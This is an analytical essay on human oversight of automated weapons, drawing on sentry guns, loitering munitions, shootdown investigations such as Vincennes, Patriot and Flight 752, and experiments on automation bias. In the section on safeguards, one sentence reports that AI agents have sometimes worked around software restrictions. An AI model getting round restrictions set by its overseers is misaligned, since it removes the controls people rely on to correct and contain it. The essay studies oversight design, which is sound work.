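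An operator can flick a switch quickly, but somebody first has to realise that the machine is about to make a mistake, and the out-of-the-loop problem makes that hard. The Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 are the obvious reason to doubt that operators will realise in time. Judgement exercised in advance has a similar weakness, because the officer who wrote the rule at noon didn't know that a helicopter would be landing at midnight with reduced radar coverage.

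So the case for a switch is very strong when a ship faces a salvo of missiles, which have nobody aboard. It gets weaker as targets become slower and as more friendly forces and civilians are nearby, and it is weakest when the targets are people.

### Guns and drones that can look for people

The Super aEgis II is a South Korean sentry gun that can detect and track a person from more than a kilometre away. Engineers at its manufacturer, DoDAAM, told the journalist Simon Parkin for a 2015 BBC article that the original version fired automatically. Customers worried that the gun might make a mistake and asked for safeguards, so the company changed it to require an operator to enter a password to unlock the gun and then give a command to shoot. The buyers' caution is encouraging, but the confirmation step was a product option that a less cautious buyer might not request.

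In Ukraine, DevDroid makes remotely controlled machine guns that use AI to detect and follow people, but the company has not given them an option to fire automatically. Vadym, who runs the company and did not give a surname, says in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that Ukrainian and Russian soldiers may be wearing the same uniform and the AI could confuse them. "We can enable it," he says of automatic fire, but the company first needs more experience and more feedback from ground forces to learn when it would be safe. Since the obstacle is trust in the software rather than the gun's hardware, a software update could add automatic fire to weapons already at the front.

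In 2026, the US Marine Corps chose a turret with a confirmation step, the Bullfrog from Allen Control Systems. It is a machine gun on a robotic mount for shooting down drones, and the initial prototype contract is worth $6.2 million. According to TechSpot, the turret detects, identifies and tracks targets by itself, then presents them to an operator who approves firing. TechSpot argues that this button press means little when software has done everything before it.

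Whether the button is a real check depends on how long the operator has. The gun is effective out to 800 metres. A small drone flying at 20 m/s takes 40 seconds to cover that distance, which is enough time to look properly at a picture. A larger attack drone at 50 m/s takes 16 seconds, and if four arrive together, the operator has 4 seconds for each. The same button can therefore be a real check against one small drone but close to a formality against four fast ones. The kind of target matters too, because a check that is adequate for a drone over an empty field may be far from adequate for a person beside a road. Company footage shows the turret switching from objects in the air to targets on the ground. TechSpot saw no software protection that would keep it from picking out people, though a promotional video can't establish that there is none.

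Outsiders disagree about whether the human confirmation step was on in the case of the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that dives onto its target and explodes. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 on the previous year's fighting in Libya, and Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) quotes the key passage. It says retreating forces "were hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". Because of the "or", the sentence does not establish that a Kargu chose a target by itself or hit anyone. The panel did state that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to the operator.

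STM, the manufacturer, had described a similar ability. According to The Standard's *Robot wars may have started*, the company said Kargu drones can select targets autonomously in a "fire and forget" mode. EurAsian Times reported that after the UN report, STM's chief executive insisted that an operator has to press a button. Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also denied that the drone had attacked autonomously, but in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* he conceded that "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field." By his account, the safeguard was Turkish military practice, under which a person gives the final order.

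STM's current product page, *KARGU*, assigns the strike entirely to the operator under the "Man-in-the-Loop principle", but also advertises a swarm whose drones recognise objects, share out tasks and prioritise targets among themselves. In a video that STM (2025) showed at an arms fair, six Kargus detect a mock vehicle and a group of personnel, split into two teams automatically and dive at both. These descriptions are compatible if an operator approves the dives, but that approval would then be almost the only difference between a supervised swarm and an autonomous one.

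### Settings, keys and rules

A safeguard can be a software setting, a physical interlock (a key, pin or missing part without which the weapon can't fire) or a rule people have to follow. The difference matters when judging a promise of human control.

| Safeguard | Who can change it | How fast | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode switch in software | Operators at the console | Probably seconds | A log entry or alert, if the system produces one |
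| Feature the manufacturer left out | The manufacturer | As fast as it can test and send an update | A new software version, which looks the same from outside |
| Physical interlock | Whoever holds the key or part | A minute to several hours | The key or part is visibly in place or missing |
| Procedural rule | The commander, or anyone who breaks it | At once | Only what people report or investigators find |

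In February 2026 the Fury, an uncrewed American combat jet, switched between two companies' autonomy programs in mid-flight and completed the same test tasks under both, according to an article from the Lieber Institute. The tests produce records that lawyers can review, which the article presents as good for accountability. But the flight also shows that inspecting an aircraft on the ground doesn't establish which software will be making its decisions an hour later.

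Traces can also be misleading. When a Patriot battery of the 1980s changed its search sector or turned its radar transmissions on or off, battalion headquarters received an alert. But the sector lines on the headquarters display did not move, so an officer who missed the alert would still see the old coverage.

Physical interlocks are slower and easier to verify. Each Patriot launcher had a key-type switch that gave the control van command of it. Once the commander authorised it, the launcher crew turned the switch and had one minute to get at least 90 metres away. The US Navy went further on ships that expected no fighting. *Weapon Posture 3*, a Navy course slide archived by the Federation of American Scientists, cites guidance from 1994 and describes the most restrictive of three settings for a ship's weapons. The crew removes the firing devices and the captain keeps them, so getting the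 weapons ready again may take several hours. The companion slide, *Weapon Posture 1*, describes the least restrictive setting, in which the devices are in place and the captain may allow automatic engagement.

Such barriers mostly guard against accidental or unauthorised firing. Most either block all firing or allow all of it, so once the key is turned and the parts are installed, they do nothing to make the crew examine each target. The Aegis firing switch has the same limit. Nuclear forces use locks that need a code from higher authority, but getting a code for every incoming missile would take far longer than a ship's crew has.

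One advantage of an interlock over a software setting is that no program can alter it. AI agents have sometimes worked around software restrictions, so an interlock is worth having when a system can plan.

Procedural rules are the most flexible kind of control and leave the least record. The Navy's postures were partly rules of this kind. *Weapon Postures & ROE*, from the same course, warns that a restrictive posture may impede a ship's ability to defend itself, so it expects captains to raise readiness when they need to and keep their superiors informed. This is sensible because it lets the person in danger act, but it creates a record only if the captain sends the message. The Navy adopted the postures after the carrier Saratoga mistakenly fired missiles at a Turkish destroyer in 1992, and *Weapon Systems Postures Purpose* counts more than 15 major weapons accidents or incidents in the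 fleet since then. Without a count for the years before, we can't tell whether the postures helped.

Designers can combine these safeguards and make automatic mode harder to enter than to leave. Entering it could require a key, a named officer and an alert at headquarters, while returning to human control could take one person pressing one button. The extra steps would delay the response to a surprise raid, so a ship's crew might turn the key on arriving in a war zone and leave it turned for weeks. For a land-based gun that tracks people, a one-minute delay would usually do much less harm, so the case for a physical barrier is stronger.

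### Unused modes and unreliable brochures

A weapon may have an automatic mode that crews never use. Work gives the example of a version of the Tomahawk missile that the Navy fielded in the early 1980s. It could search an area of sea for an enemy ship by itself, but no crew ever fired it in combat. The Pentagon also developed and successfully tested LOCAAS, a flying munition that hunted for missile launchers, but decided not to field it because leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high. Druggan says that crews use auto special "only in certain situations" but does not say how often those situations arise. The Patriot manual and the Navy slides are also decades old, so current procedures may be stricter or looser.

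Sellers have reasons to exaggerate autonomy to buyers and to play it down to critics. StrategyPage's *Ukraine Creates a Killer Robot* (2023) said DevDroid's software could tell Ukrainian soldiers from Russian ones, but the company later told the BBC that the software might fail to do so. United24 Media's *Ukraine's machine gun robot takes on Russian assault and wins* describes autonomous "engagement" by one of the firm's robots. Either the company has since enabled automatic fire or, more likely, the writer used "engagement" loosely to mean aiming. In one press release, STM called a version of the Kargu that homes in on radio signals "fully autonomous" and then described its test strike as a dive "under operator control".

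STM's statements after the UN report need the same caution, since a company accused of building the first killer robot has good reason to emphasize the operator's control. Finding out which setting a crew used on a given day would require the unit's standing orders and the weapon's logs, which usually become public only after something has gone badly wrong.

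## What accident investigations found

After a shootdown, investigators can obtain the crew's settings, their orders and sometimes a second-by-second log. Outsiders almost never see this information. Four cases have produced enough detail to work out which safeguards the crews had and how they lost them. These cases involved five aircraft and 469 deaths.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

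On 3 July 1988, during the Iran–Iraq War, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried the Aegis combat system, which the Navy had hardly used in battle. The main source is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed it. Fogarty's team had the ship's data tapes, which contradicted much of what the crew remembered.

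Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used.

| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | The ship's radar detects the aircraft at 900 feet |
| 06:50 | 40 | The ship is sending radio warnings, which nobody answers. An operator picks up a military transponder code, and the crew labels the aircraft an F-14 fighter |
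| 06:51 | 28 | The captain proposes to fire at 20 miles. The task force commander agrees but wants more warnings first |
| 06:52 | 20 | The captain holds fire. The aircraft is climbing through 10,000 feet |
| 06:53 | 15–16 | The last warning goes out. Soon afterwards a console operator reports that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | about 9 | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, still climbing |

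Humans were about as involved in this engagement as Aegis allows. The captain had to turn a key, a superior officer had agreed, and several people between the radar consoles and the captain were supposed to check what the consoles showed. But all of these checks relied on the same few reports, the most important of which were wrong.

The first wrong report was the transponder code. The operator's equipment picked up replies from a set area of sky, which the operator had placed over Bandar Abbas, and that area did not move with the airliner as it flew away. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so Crist and Crowe both thought the code might have come from a different aircraft, perhaps a military one on the ground. The ship received the code only in the first minutes of the flight, and the main radar system never picked it up.

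The second was the altitude. The tapes show a continuous climb, but the tactical information coordinator, a member of the air-defence team, kept calling out that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, and was yelling by the end. The coordinator's own display would have shown the opposite. A psychiatrist and a physiologist whom Fogarty called in suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone already convinced of what is happening rejects or misperceives figures that don't fit. Three other people on watch backed up the false report, though it is unclear whether they reached it independently. If they were repeating what they had heard, their reports added no evidence to the coordinator's.

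The ship had a two-person check of a sort, but the captain had accidentally weakened it. For operations in the Gulf, the captain had moved the ship's best air-warfare officer to a more senior seat, leaving the original post to someone who had qualified only through on-the-job training. Crist wrote that this "in effect denied a double check" on the radar operators' reports. The experienced officer then passed the report of a descent to the captain without looking at the display directly in front of them, which would have shown the altitude rising.

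The task force commander was no better placed to catch the mistake. The crew of the Vincennes had reported an approaching Iranian F-14, so the commander could judge whether to shoot at an F-14 but could not check that the aircraft was one.

Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, arguing that without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been an "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe probably has a point, but it shifts the problem to the local instructions, which told crews to label all tracks that started in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". An airliner leaving Bandar Abbas therefore began its flight as a presumed enemy, and somebody had to clear it within seven minutes. Crist ordered a correction to those instructions.

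The captain learned of the threat about four minutes before firing and had less than a minute for the final decision, but checking the altitude would have taken only a glance. Crowe accepted that a crew in battle cannot double-check everything, and recommended that a senior officer confirm the most important reports, especially any that change the crew's understanding of the situation just as the captain is about to fire. Crowe also wanted the ship's large screens, which could not show altitude in real time, to indicate whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Crist suggested a programme to study how stress affects crews, with simulated battles that include overload. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci also announced psychological testing for Aegis operators.

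The errors persisted after the engagement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, the ship's report to headquarters conflicted with its tapes, and Crowe's first public account wrongly described the airliner as diving, outside its air corridor and flying at more than 500 mph. Without the tapes, the crew's sincere but mistaken testimony might have become the official version.

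### Did the crew distrust the machine?

Vincennes has since become a common example in the debate on how soldiers treat computer advice, though writers don't always use it to illustrate the same thing. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses it as an example of algorithm aversion. The paper says that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output under extreme stress.

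The Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had the aircraft's correct altitude and course, and a transponder code of the kind that airliners use, although military aircraft can use it too. Aegis did not combine these into advice that the aircraft was an airliner, so the crew had no such advice to reject. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that this remained a matter for human judgement.

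The crew had accurate machine data but went with something else. They also believed one machine reading, the single military code, far too readily, so the case involves both too little trust in a machine and too much. The senior air-warfare officer trusted colleagues most, and testified, "[D]ata to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

The label matters because the usual remedies are opposites. If the crew was averse to algorithms, trainers should teach crews to rely more on the system. Fifteen years later, investigators found Patriot crews who had learned to rely on their system.

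### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets in eleven days and killed three airmen.

The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, a summary of the British board of inquiry, explains that the battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, so its crew believed they were the target.

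That classification had two causes. The Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder did not reply, probably because of a power failure, although it appeared to the aircrew to be working normally, FlightGlobal reported. The computer's programmers had also based its definition of an anti-radiation missile on the many types available worldwide, which made it broad enough to fit a jet descending to land. The board thought the definition should have been "much tauter" and based on what Iraq was known to have, according to a copy of its findings in the forum thread *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*.

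A person still had to confirm the decision to fire, with about a minute to do so. The British board found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training covered generic threats rather than false alarms. This training made crews more likely to confirm an engagement than to question it. The board also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

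The battery was also operating in what the British called autonomous mode. This meant that it was working alone, without its communications equipment, not that it was firing automatically. As a result, the crew lacked the wider air picture that might have shown a British jet returning.

American and British investigators drew different lessons. US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", followed the rules and not been negligent, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that the rules themselves were at fault because they were "not sufficiently robust" to keep a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder from being classed as a missile (Hansard, 2004). Both findings can be true. If a crew can follow every rule and still kill two allies, disciplining the crew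 will not prevent another shootdown.

In the next accident, on 2 April, a Patriot battery killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) gives the fullest public account of what the people involved did. Patriot's computer had generated a false track and classed it as an incoming ballistic missile. The launchers were on standby and could not fire. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the battery to bring its launchers to ready, intending to prepare for a shot. But the battery was in automatic mode and only the standby setting was preventing it from firing, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

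In this account, nobody decided to shoot. The crew had the system in automatic mode and the launchers on standby. Each setting was reasonable by itself, but standby worked as an interlock, and with the system in automatic mode, the order to lift it allowed the system to fire. The person who lifted it apparently believed that someone would still have to decide whether to shoot. A simple remedy, in principle, is a console that could warn that the system is in automatic mode and will fire as soon as the launchers are ready.

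In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It criticised the friend-or-foe equipment and the poor connections between batteries and the wider air picture. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The task force recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the system's major actions.

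John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since its early years, examined how the crews had come to trust it so much. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces this trust to two habits. Designers had automated one function after another without asking what job this left for the operators, and the Army had then trained operators in routine drills, as if a more automated weapon needed less expertise. Hawley argues that it needs more, because operators must understand both air defence and the computer's weaknesses to notice when the computer is wrong. Drills in which the computer always turns out to be right teach neither. In his view, the Army was much readier to fix the equipment than to change the training.

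This is the strongest evidence in the four cases that a formal human role can gradually weaken in practice while the manuals stay the same. But the evidence covers only one weapon in one army, and Hawley studied that weapon because it had failed.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, an air-defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian airliner minutes after it left Tehran and killed all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation, but had left its civil airspace open.

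Iran's civil aviation authority said in its final report of March 2021 that the crew of a Russian-made Tor mobile launcher had not properly realigned its radar after the unit moved it. This made directions on the operator's display wrong by 107 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport looked like something approaching Tehran from the southwest.

The operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre about 25 seconds after detecting it, but the message did not get through. About 20 seconds later, having heard nothing, the operator fired the first of two missiles, although the rules required the centre's approval before any launch.

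A missing answer should have blocked the launch, but the confirmation step was only a rule, and nothing in the launcher enforced it. The operator expected an American cruise missile at any moment and treated silence as permission to fire. Without anyone deciding to change it, the confirmation step had become an override, meaning that a launch would go ahead unless someone stopped it.

Accounts differ on how much time the operator had to decide. The commander of the Guards' aerospace force said soon after the shootdown that it was ten seconds, but the official timeline shows about 45 seconds between detection and launch. Even 45 seconds is short, but a glance at a flight schedule or a second radar would have taken less time and might have saved the aircraft.

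A more basic reason for caution is that Iran was investigating its own armed forces. In June 2021, a Canadian government forensic team reported no evidence that the shootdown was premeditated, but blamed a longer chain of decisions by Iranian civil and military authorities, including the decision to leave the airspace open. Iran's recommendations dealt mainly with how states and airlines should handle airspace near a conflict. That focus was sensible, because closing the airspace would have protected the airliner whatever the operator did, but it left largely unexplained why a crew could fire a misaligned weapon without approval.

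### USS Gettysburg

The Gettysburg's crew mistook two returning American jets for cruise missiles. The crew had better equipment than in any of the earlier cases and, on paper, more people who could have stopped the shot. The Navy published its investigation in December 2025, with many of the conclusions redacted.

The investigators' most important finding for this question is that people on watch across the carrier strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, but did not apply the "forceful backup" that their training required. The investigators also found that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stepped in to stop the second shot. People had the time and authority to override but did not, so the machine's speed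 was not the main problem.

Part of the reason was that the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the strike group it was supposed to defend, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. The cruiser took no part in planning that night's strike on Yemen, and several of those on watch did not know when or by what route the jets would return. The watch was also changing over as the jets came back.

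Subordinates will struggle to speak up forcefully about a track if they don't know which aircraft are due back. A rule that they must object to bad decisions therefore depends on them having the information to do so.

Investigators also faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology, as Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reported. But the technology was less reliable than the crew had reason to think. One Navy officer told The War Zone that the fault in the identification system affected ships across the fleet, and another said that the Navy had spent over $55 million since the incident on correcting Aegis. The Navy also began 15 training initiatives. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions none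 of the equipment problems and instead lists too little joint training, a lack of backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the strike group.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, published a more detailed account in February 2025, in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote before the findings came out and relied on unofficial sources, so the details are uncertain. By his account, one operator on the Gettysburg had received a correct friendly reply from the jet before the radar lost it. Another had recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the message got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier said over the radio that the jet was friendly, but not insistently enough for anyone to act on it. If that is right, at least three people had identified the jet as friendly, and the ship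 had no reliable way to get that information to the captain in time.

### When silence counts as evidence

In four of the five shootdowns, the crew drew a conclusion from the absence of something that should have arrived. The exception is the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, in which the computer was tracking an object that did not exist.

| Aircraft | What was missing | How the crew took it | Why it was missing |
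|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | An answer to radio warnings | Hostile intent | The pilots were apparently not listening on that frequency |
| RAF Tornado | A transponder reply | An enemy missile | Suspected power failure in the jet |
| Flight 752 | An answer from the coordination centre | No reason to wait | The message had not got through |
| The Gettysburg's F/A-18 | A friendly signal on the ship's displays | An enemy missile | Faults in the identification equipment and data link |

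A missing reply is stronger evidence of an enemy when friendly aircraft rarely fail to reply. Suppose that one contact in ten is an enemy missile, which never replies, and the rest are friendly aircraft. If working equipment fails to get a reply from only 1% of friendly aircraft, a silent contact has about a 92% chance of being a missile. If faulty equipment fails to get a reply from half of them, the chance is only about 18%. The display looks the same in both cases, so a captain who doesn't know that the equipment is faulty will have good reason to believe that a silent contact is a missile, even though it probably isn't.

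The Gettysburg had an automatic safeguard against this. Eyer explains that the ship's missile system sends an identification signal to every target before firing and blocks the shot if it receives a positive friendly reply. If there is no reply, the shot goes ahead, so the safeguard fails whenever the equipment it depends on fails, and the crew gets no warning. Designers can't have the system block every shot at a target that doesn't reply, because it would then never fire at a real missile. They could have it test itself against aircraft known to be friendly, such as the ship's own helicopter, and warn the captain when those don't show up as friendly.

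The check happens before the engagement, so it adds little time during it. It is one of the few remedies that would help a crew with four seconds to act as much as a crew with four minutes.

### Passive supervisors and convenient culprits

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems worldwide, then examined how people and machines interacted in four cases where systems shot down the wrong aircraft: Vincennes, the Patriots, Flight 752 and Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in 2014. They conclude that as designers handed more tasks to machines, operators went from active control to "passive supervision", a role that is both minimal and impossibly complex. They also argue that decades of such practice have led governments to accept a reduced human role as normal, while diplomats debate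 the issue as if it lay in the future.

The argument fits the Patriots very well but the other cases less well. The Vincennes crew were doing too much rather than too little, because they were fighting a gun battle, shouting on the radio circuits and identifying aircraft by hand. The Tor operator in Tehran was not passive either, having acted without authority. But Bode and Watts are right about what a supervisor needs in all of these cases: an understanding of how the system reaches its decisions and where it is weak, enough knowledge of the situation, and the ability to question the machine. Four years after the study came out, the Gettysburg's crew lacked the first two and so could not question the machine.

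When an automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest human, who may have had little control over what the system did. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for this pattern, which *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash. Elish developed the idea from civilian cases, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447.

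The military cases support Elish in part. When Fogarty's findings leaked in 1988, Time ran them under the headline *Blaming Men, Not Machines* and reported that Navy officers had feared for the reputation of Aegis. An Iranian military court convicted ten people over Flight 752 in 2023 and gave the launcher's commander by far the heaviest sentence. The Navy's investigators blamed the Gettysburg's captain more than anyone else, for a decision made with equipment that later cost $55 million to fix. Eyer recalls that Navy staff used to call a ship's commanding officer "the sacrificial captain", because blaming one person prevents further questions.

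But this pattern does not always hold. Nobody on the Vincennes faced discipline, and Carlucci even had one administrative censure withdrawn. Central Command cleared the crew that shot down the Tornado. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander above the Gettysburg, wrote "I failed to effectively assess the total risk", according to *Five minutes of chaos* in Air Force Times. In the first two cases, the explanation faulted the operators or their procedures, but nobody was punished. Families of the dead might reasonably object to that more than to operators being used as a crumple zone.

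Blame should depend on whether the person could realistically have acted differently. By that standard, the headquarters officer in the second Patriot case deserves little blame, and the people on the carrier who kept quiet for five minutes deserve more. Attributing every failure to the system would also ignore the responsibility of the officer who could have seen the correct altitude at a glance.

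### The engagements nobody investigates

Navies and armies hold inquiries when somebody shoots down the wrong aircraft, but seldom when somebody catches the mistake before firing. So these cases can show how a safeguard fails, but not how often it fails.

This selection problem distorts findings about causes as well as estimates of rates. Suppose investigators find over-trust in the machine in nine accidents out of ten. If crews over-trust it in 60% of all engagements, an accident is six times as likely with over-trust as without it. If they do so in 90% of all engagements, over-trust is no more common in accidents than in other engagements and makes no difference to the risk. The inquiry reports would be the same in both cases.

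Failures seem rare compared with the few available counts of opportunities for error. The Defense Science Board task force counted some 41,000 coalition flights in the 2003 war and about 60 Patriot units watching them, which meant potentially millions of chances for a mistake. It pointed out that with so many chances, even a very unlikely failure could be expected to happen. Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times in the 14 months before the Gettysburg's mistake. But a low failure rate per flight doesn't show that crews supervised well, because most of those flights never came close to triggering an engagement and so didn't test their supervision. It would be more useful to compare failures with the number of times a crew or its computer wrongly marked a friendly or civilian aircraft for attack, but no armed force publishes that number.

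Inquiries also look at only one kind of mistake at a time. After the frigate USS Stark failed to defend itself against two Iraqi missiles in May 1987, the Navy's commanders in the Gulf received revised rules stressing that they need not wait until someone shot at them. USS Vincennes was operating under those rules when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 a year later. Nobody has shown that the rules caused the shootdown, but each inquiry pushes crews to avoid the latest mistake, which raises the risk of the opposite one.

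Some cases of successful restraint are on record, mostly by accident. The best known is that of the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983. The Vincennes's captain held fire at 20 miles because the supposed fighter was emitting none of the electronic signals expected of an attacker, so the safeguard worked for more than a minute. The Gettysburg marked a third jet as a target but did not shoot, and the public version of the investigation does not make clear why. On 2 July 1988, the day before Vincennes fired, USS Halsey warned away what looked like a threatening Iranian F-14 in the same waters, an encounter that Crowe's review covers in one sentence.

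## Experiments on people who receive AI targeting advice

Accident investigators seldom learn how often a machine was wrong or how often its operators noticed. Experimenters can measure both, because they can give volunteers advice they know is false and count how many follow it. Since 2024, four research teams have published experiments on AI advice in simulated military decisions, and the results seem to conflict. Volunteers in one study changed most of their answers when a robot disagreed at random, while American officer cadets in another seldom switched to a wrong answer. Israeli military personnel trusted AI less than they trusted human intelligence officers. Australian cadets made much the same shooting decisions whether an AI label was right, wrong or missing.

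A confirmation step will stop few of the machine's mistakes if people tend towards automation bias. It will stop more if they tend towards algorithm aversion, but they will then also reject good advice.

### Giving way to wrong advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found the most deference. Its first experiment had 135 undergraduates, and its second had 423 American adults online. Each participant supervised a simulated drone over 12 locations. At each one, they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. Participants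 had no time limit for the decision and never learned whether they had been right.

The robot disagreed at random in half of the trials, whether or not the participant was right. In the first experiment, participants reversed 58.3% of their identifications when it disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In the second, they reversed 67.3%, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy could fall that far because the participants' first answers were usually right, so the robot was usually contradicting a correct answer when it disagreed.

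The experimenters tried to make the stakes feel real by showing participants pictures of civilians, including children, and the devastation after a drone strike. The robot's appearance mattered little. Online participants reversed 67.9% of their answers with an expressive humanoid and 65.1% with a plain machine that gave its opinions in a text box. The humanoid's appeal therefore doesn't explain the finding, which matters because real targeting software has no face either.

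The participants may not have been unreasonable. On average they were only about 55% confident in their first answers, and those in the second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred that the robot was faulty, since it had said it could make mistakes and then disagreed with them half the time. But 12 trials offer little evidence of that. Someone who is right 72% of the time would disagree with a robot that is right 90% of the time in about four trials out of 12, and with a robot that answers at random in about six, a difference few people could notice.

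The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison, so it can't show that people defer to AI more than they would to a colleague. It does show that a confirmation step is of little use when the person has only a shaky memory to check the machine's answer against.

In a second line of research, participants could check the advice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran an experiment in 2022, published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants compared an aircraft's wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After answering, they received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Those with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little were the most prone to automation bias, or wrongly following the advice, and this bias levelled off among those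 who knew the most.

### What the West Point percentages measure

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 respondents to the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages are shares of different things, so they are easy to misread.

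| Measure | Share of which trials | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | All easy trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, adjusted for differences between the groups | Easy trials in which the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | All easy trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Each person classified five easier aircraft and five harder ones. Kahn and colleagues used only the easier trials for these figures, because a feature was hidden in some of the harder ones and nobody could check the advice. That left 516 trials with AI advice for the cadets and 1,592 for the civilians. The AI was right in about half of these trials, which therefore had no wrong advice to follow. Excluding that half and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI roughly doubles the rates, to 8.3% for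 the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians.

Even the adjusted figures understate how often people gave up a correct answer, because they include people whose first answer already matched the AI's mistake. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and civilians 52%, barely better than guessing. If they did equally well in the real trials, cadets switched from a correct answer to a wrong one about 11% of the time, and civilians about 35%. These rough estimates are more comparable to the reversal rates of 58% and 67% in the robot experiments.

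The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues conclude that rejecting correct advice was far more common than following wrong advice, and about equally common in both groups. But the cadets' 44.4% represents 229 trials, and the AI was right in only about 258. That would mean the cadets rejected nearly nine out of ten correct suggestions on a task they mostly got right by themselves. The count almost certainly includes cadets who answered correctly, saw that the AI agreed and left their answer alone. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The comparison of automation bias still holds, but the figures are very weak evidence about aversion.

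The difference between the groups also has several possible explanations. The cadets took the test three years after the civilians, and many people gained experience with AI chatbots in that time. Kahn and colleagues respond that identifying an aircraft from its wings doesn't depend on technological knowledge, and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably changed little. They accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI came from those three years. The cadets were also all at one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries, and 72% of the cadets were men, against 43% of the civilians. Military training may well explain the cadets' better results, but testing cadets and civilians in the same month would give much stronger evidence.

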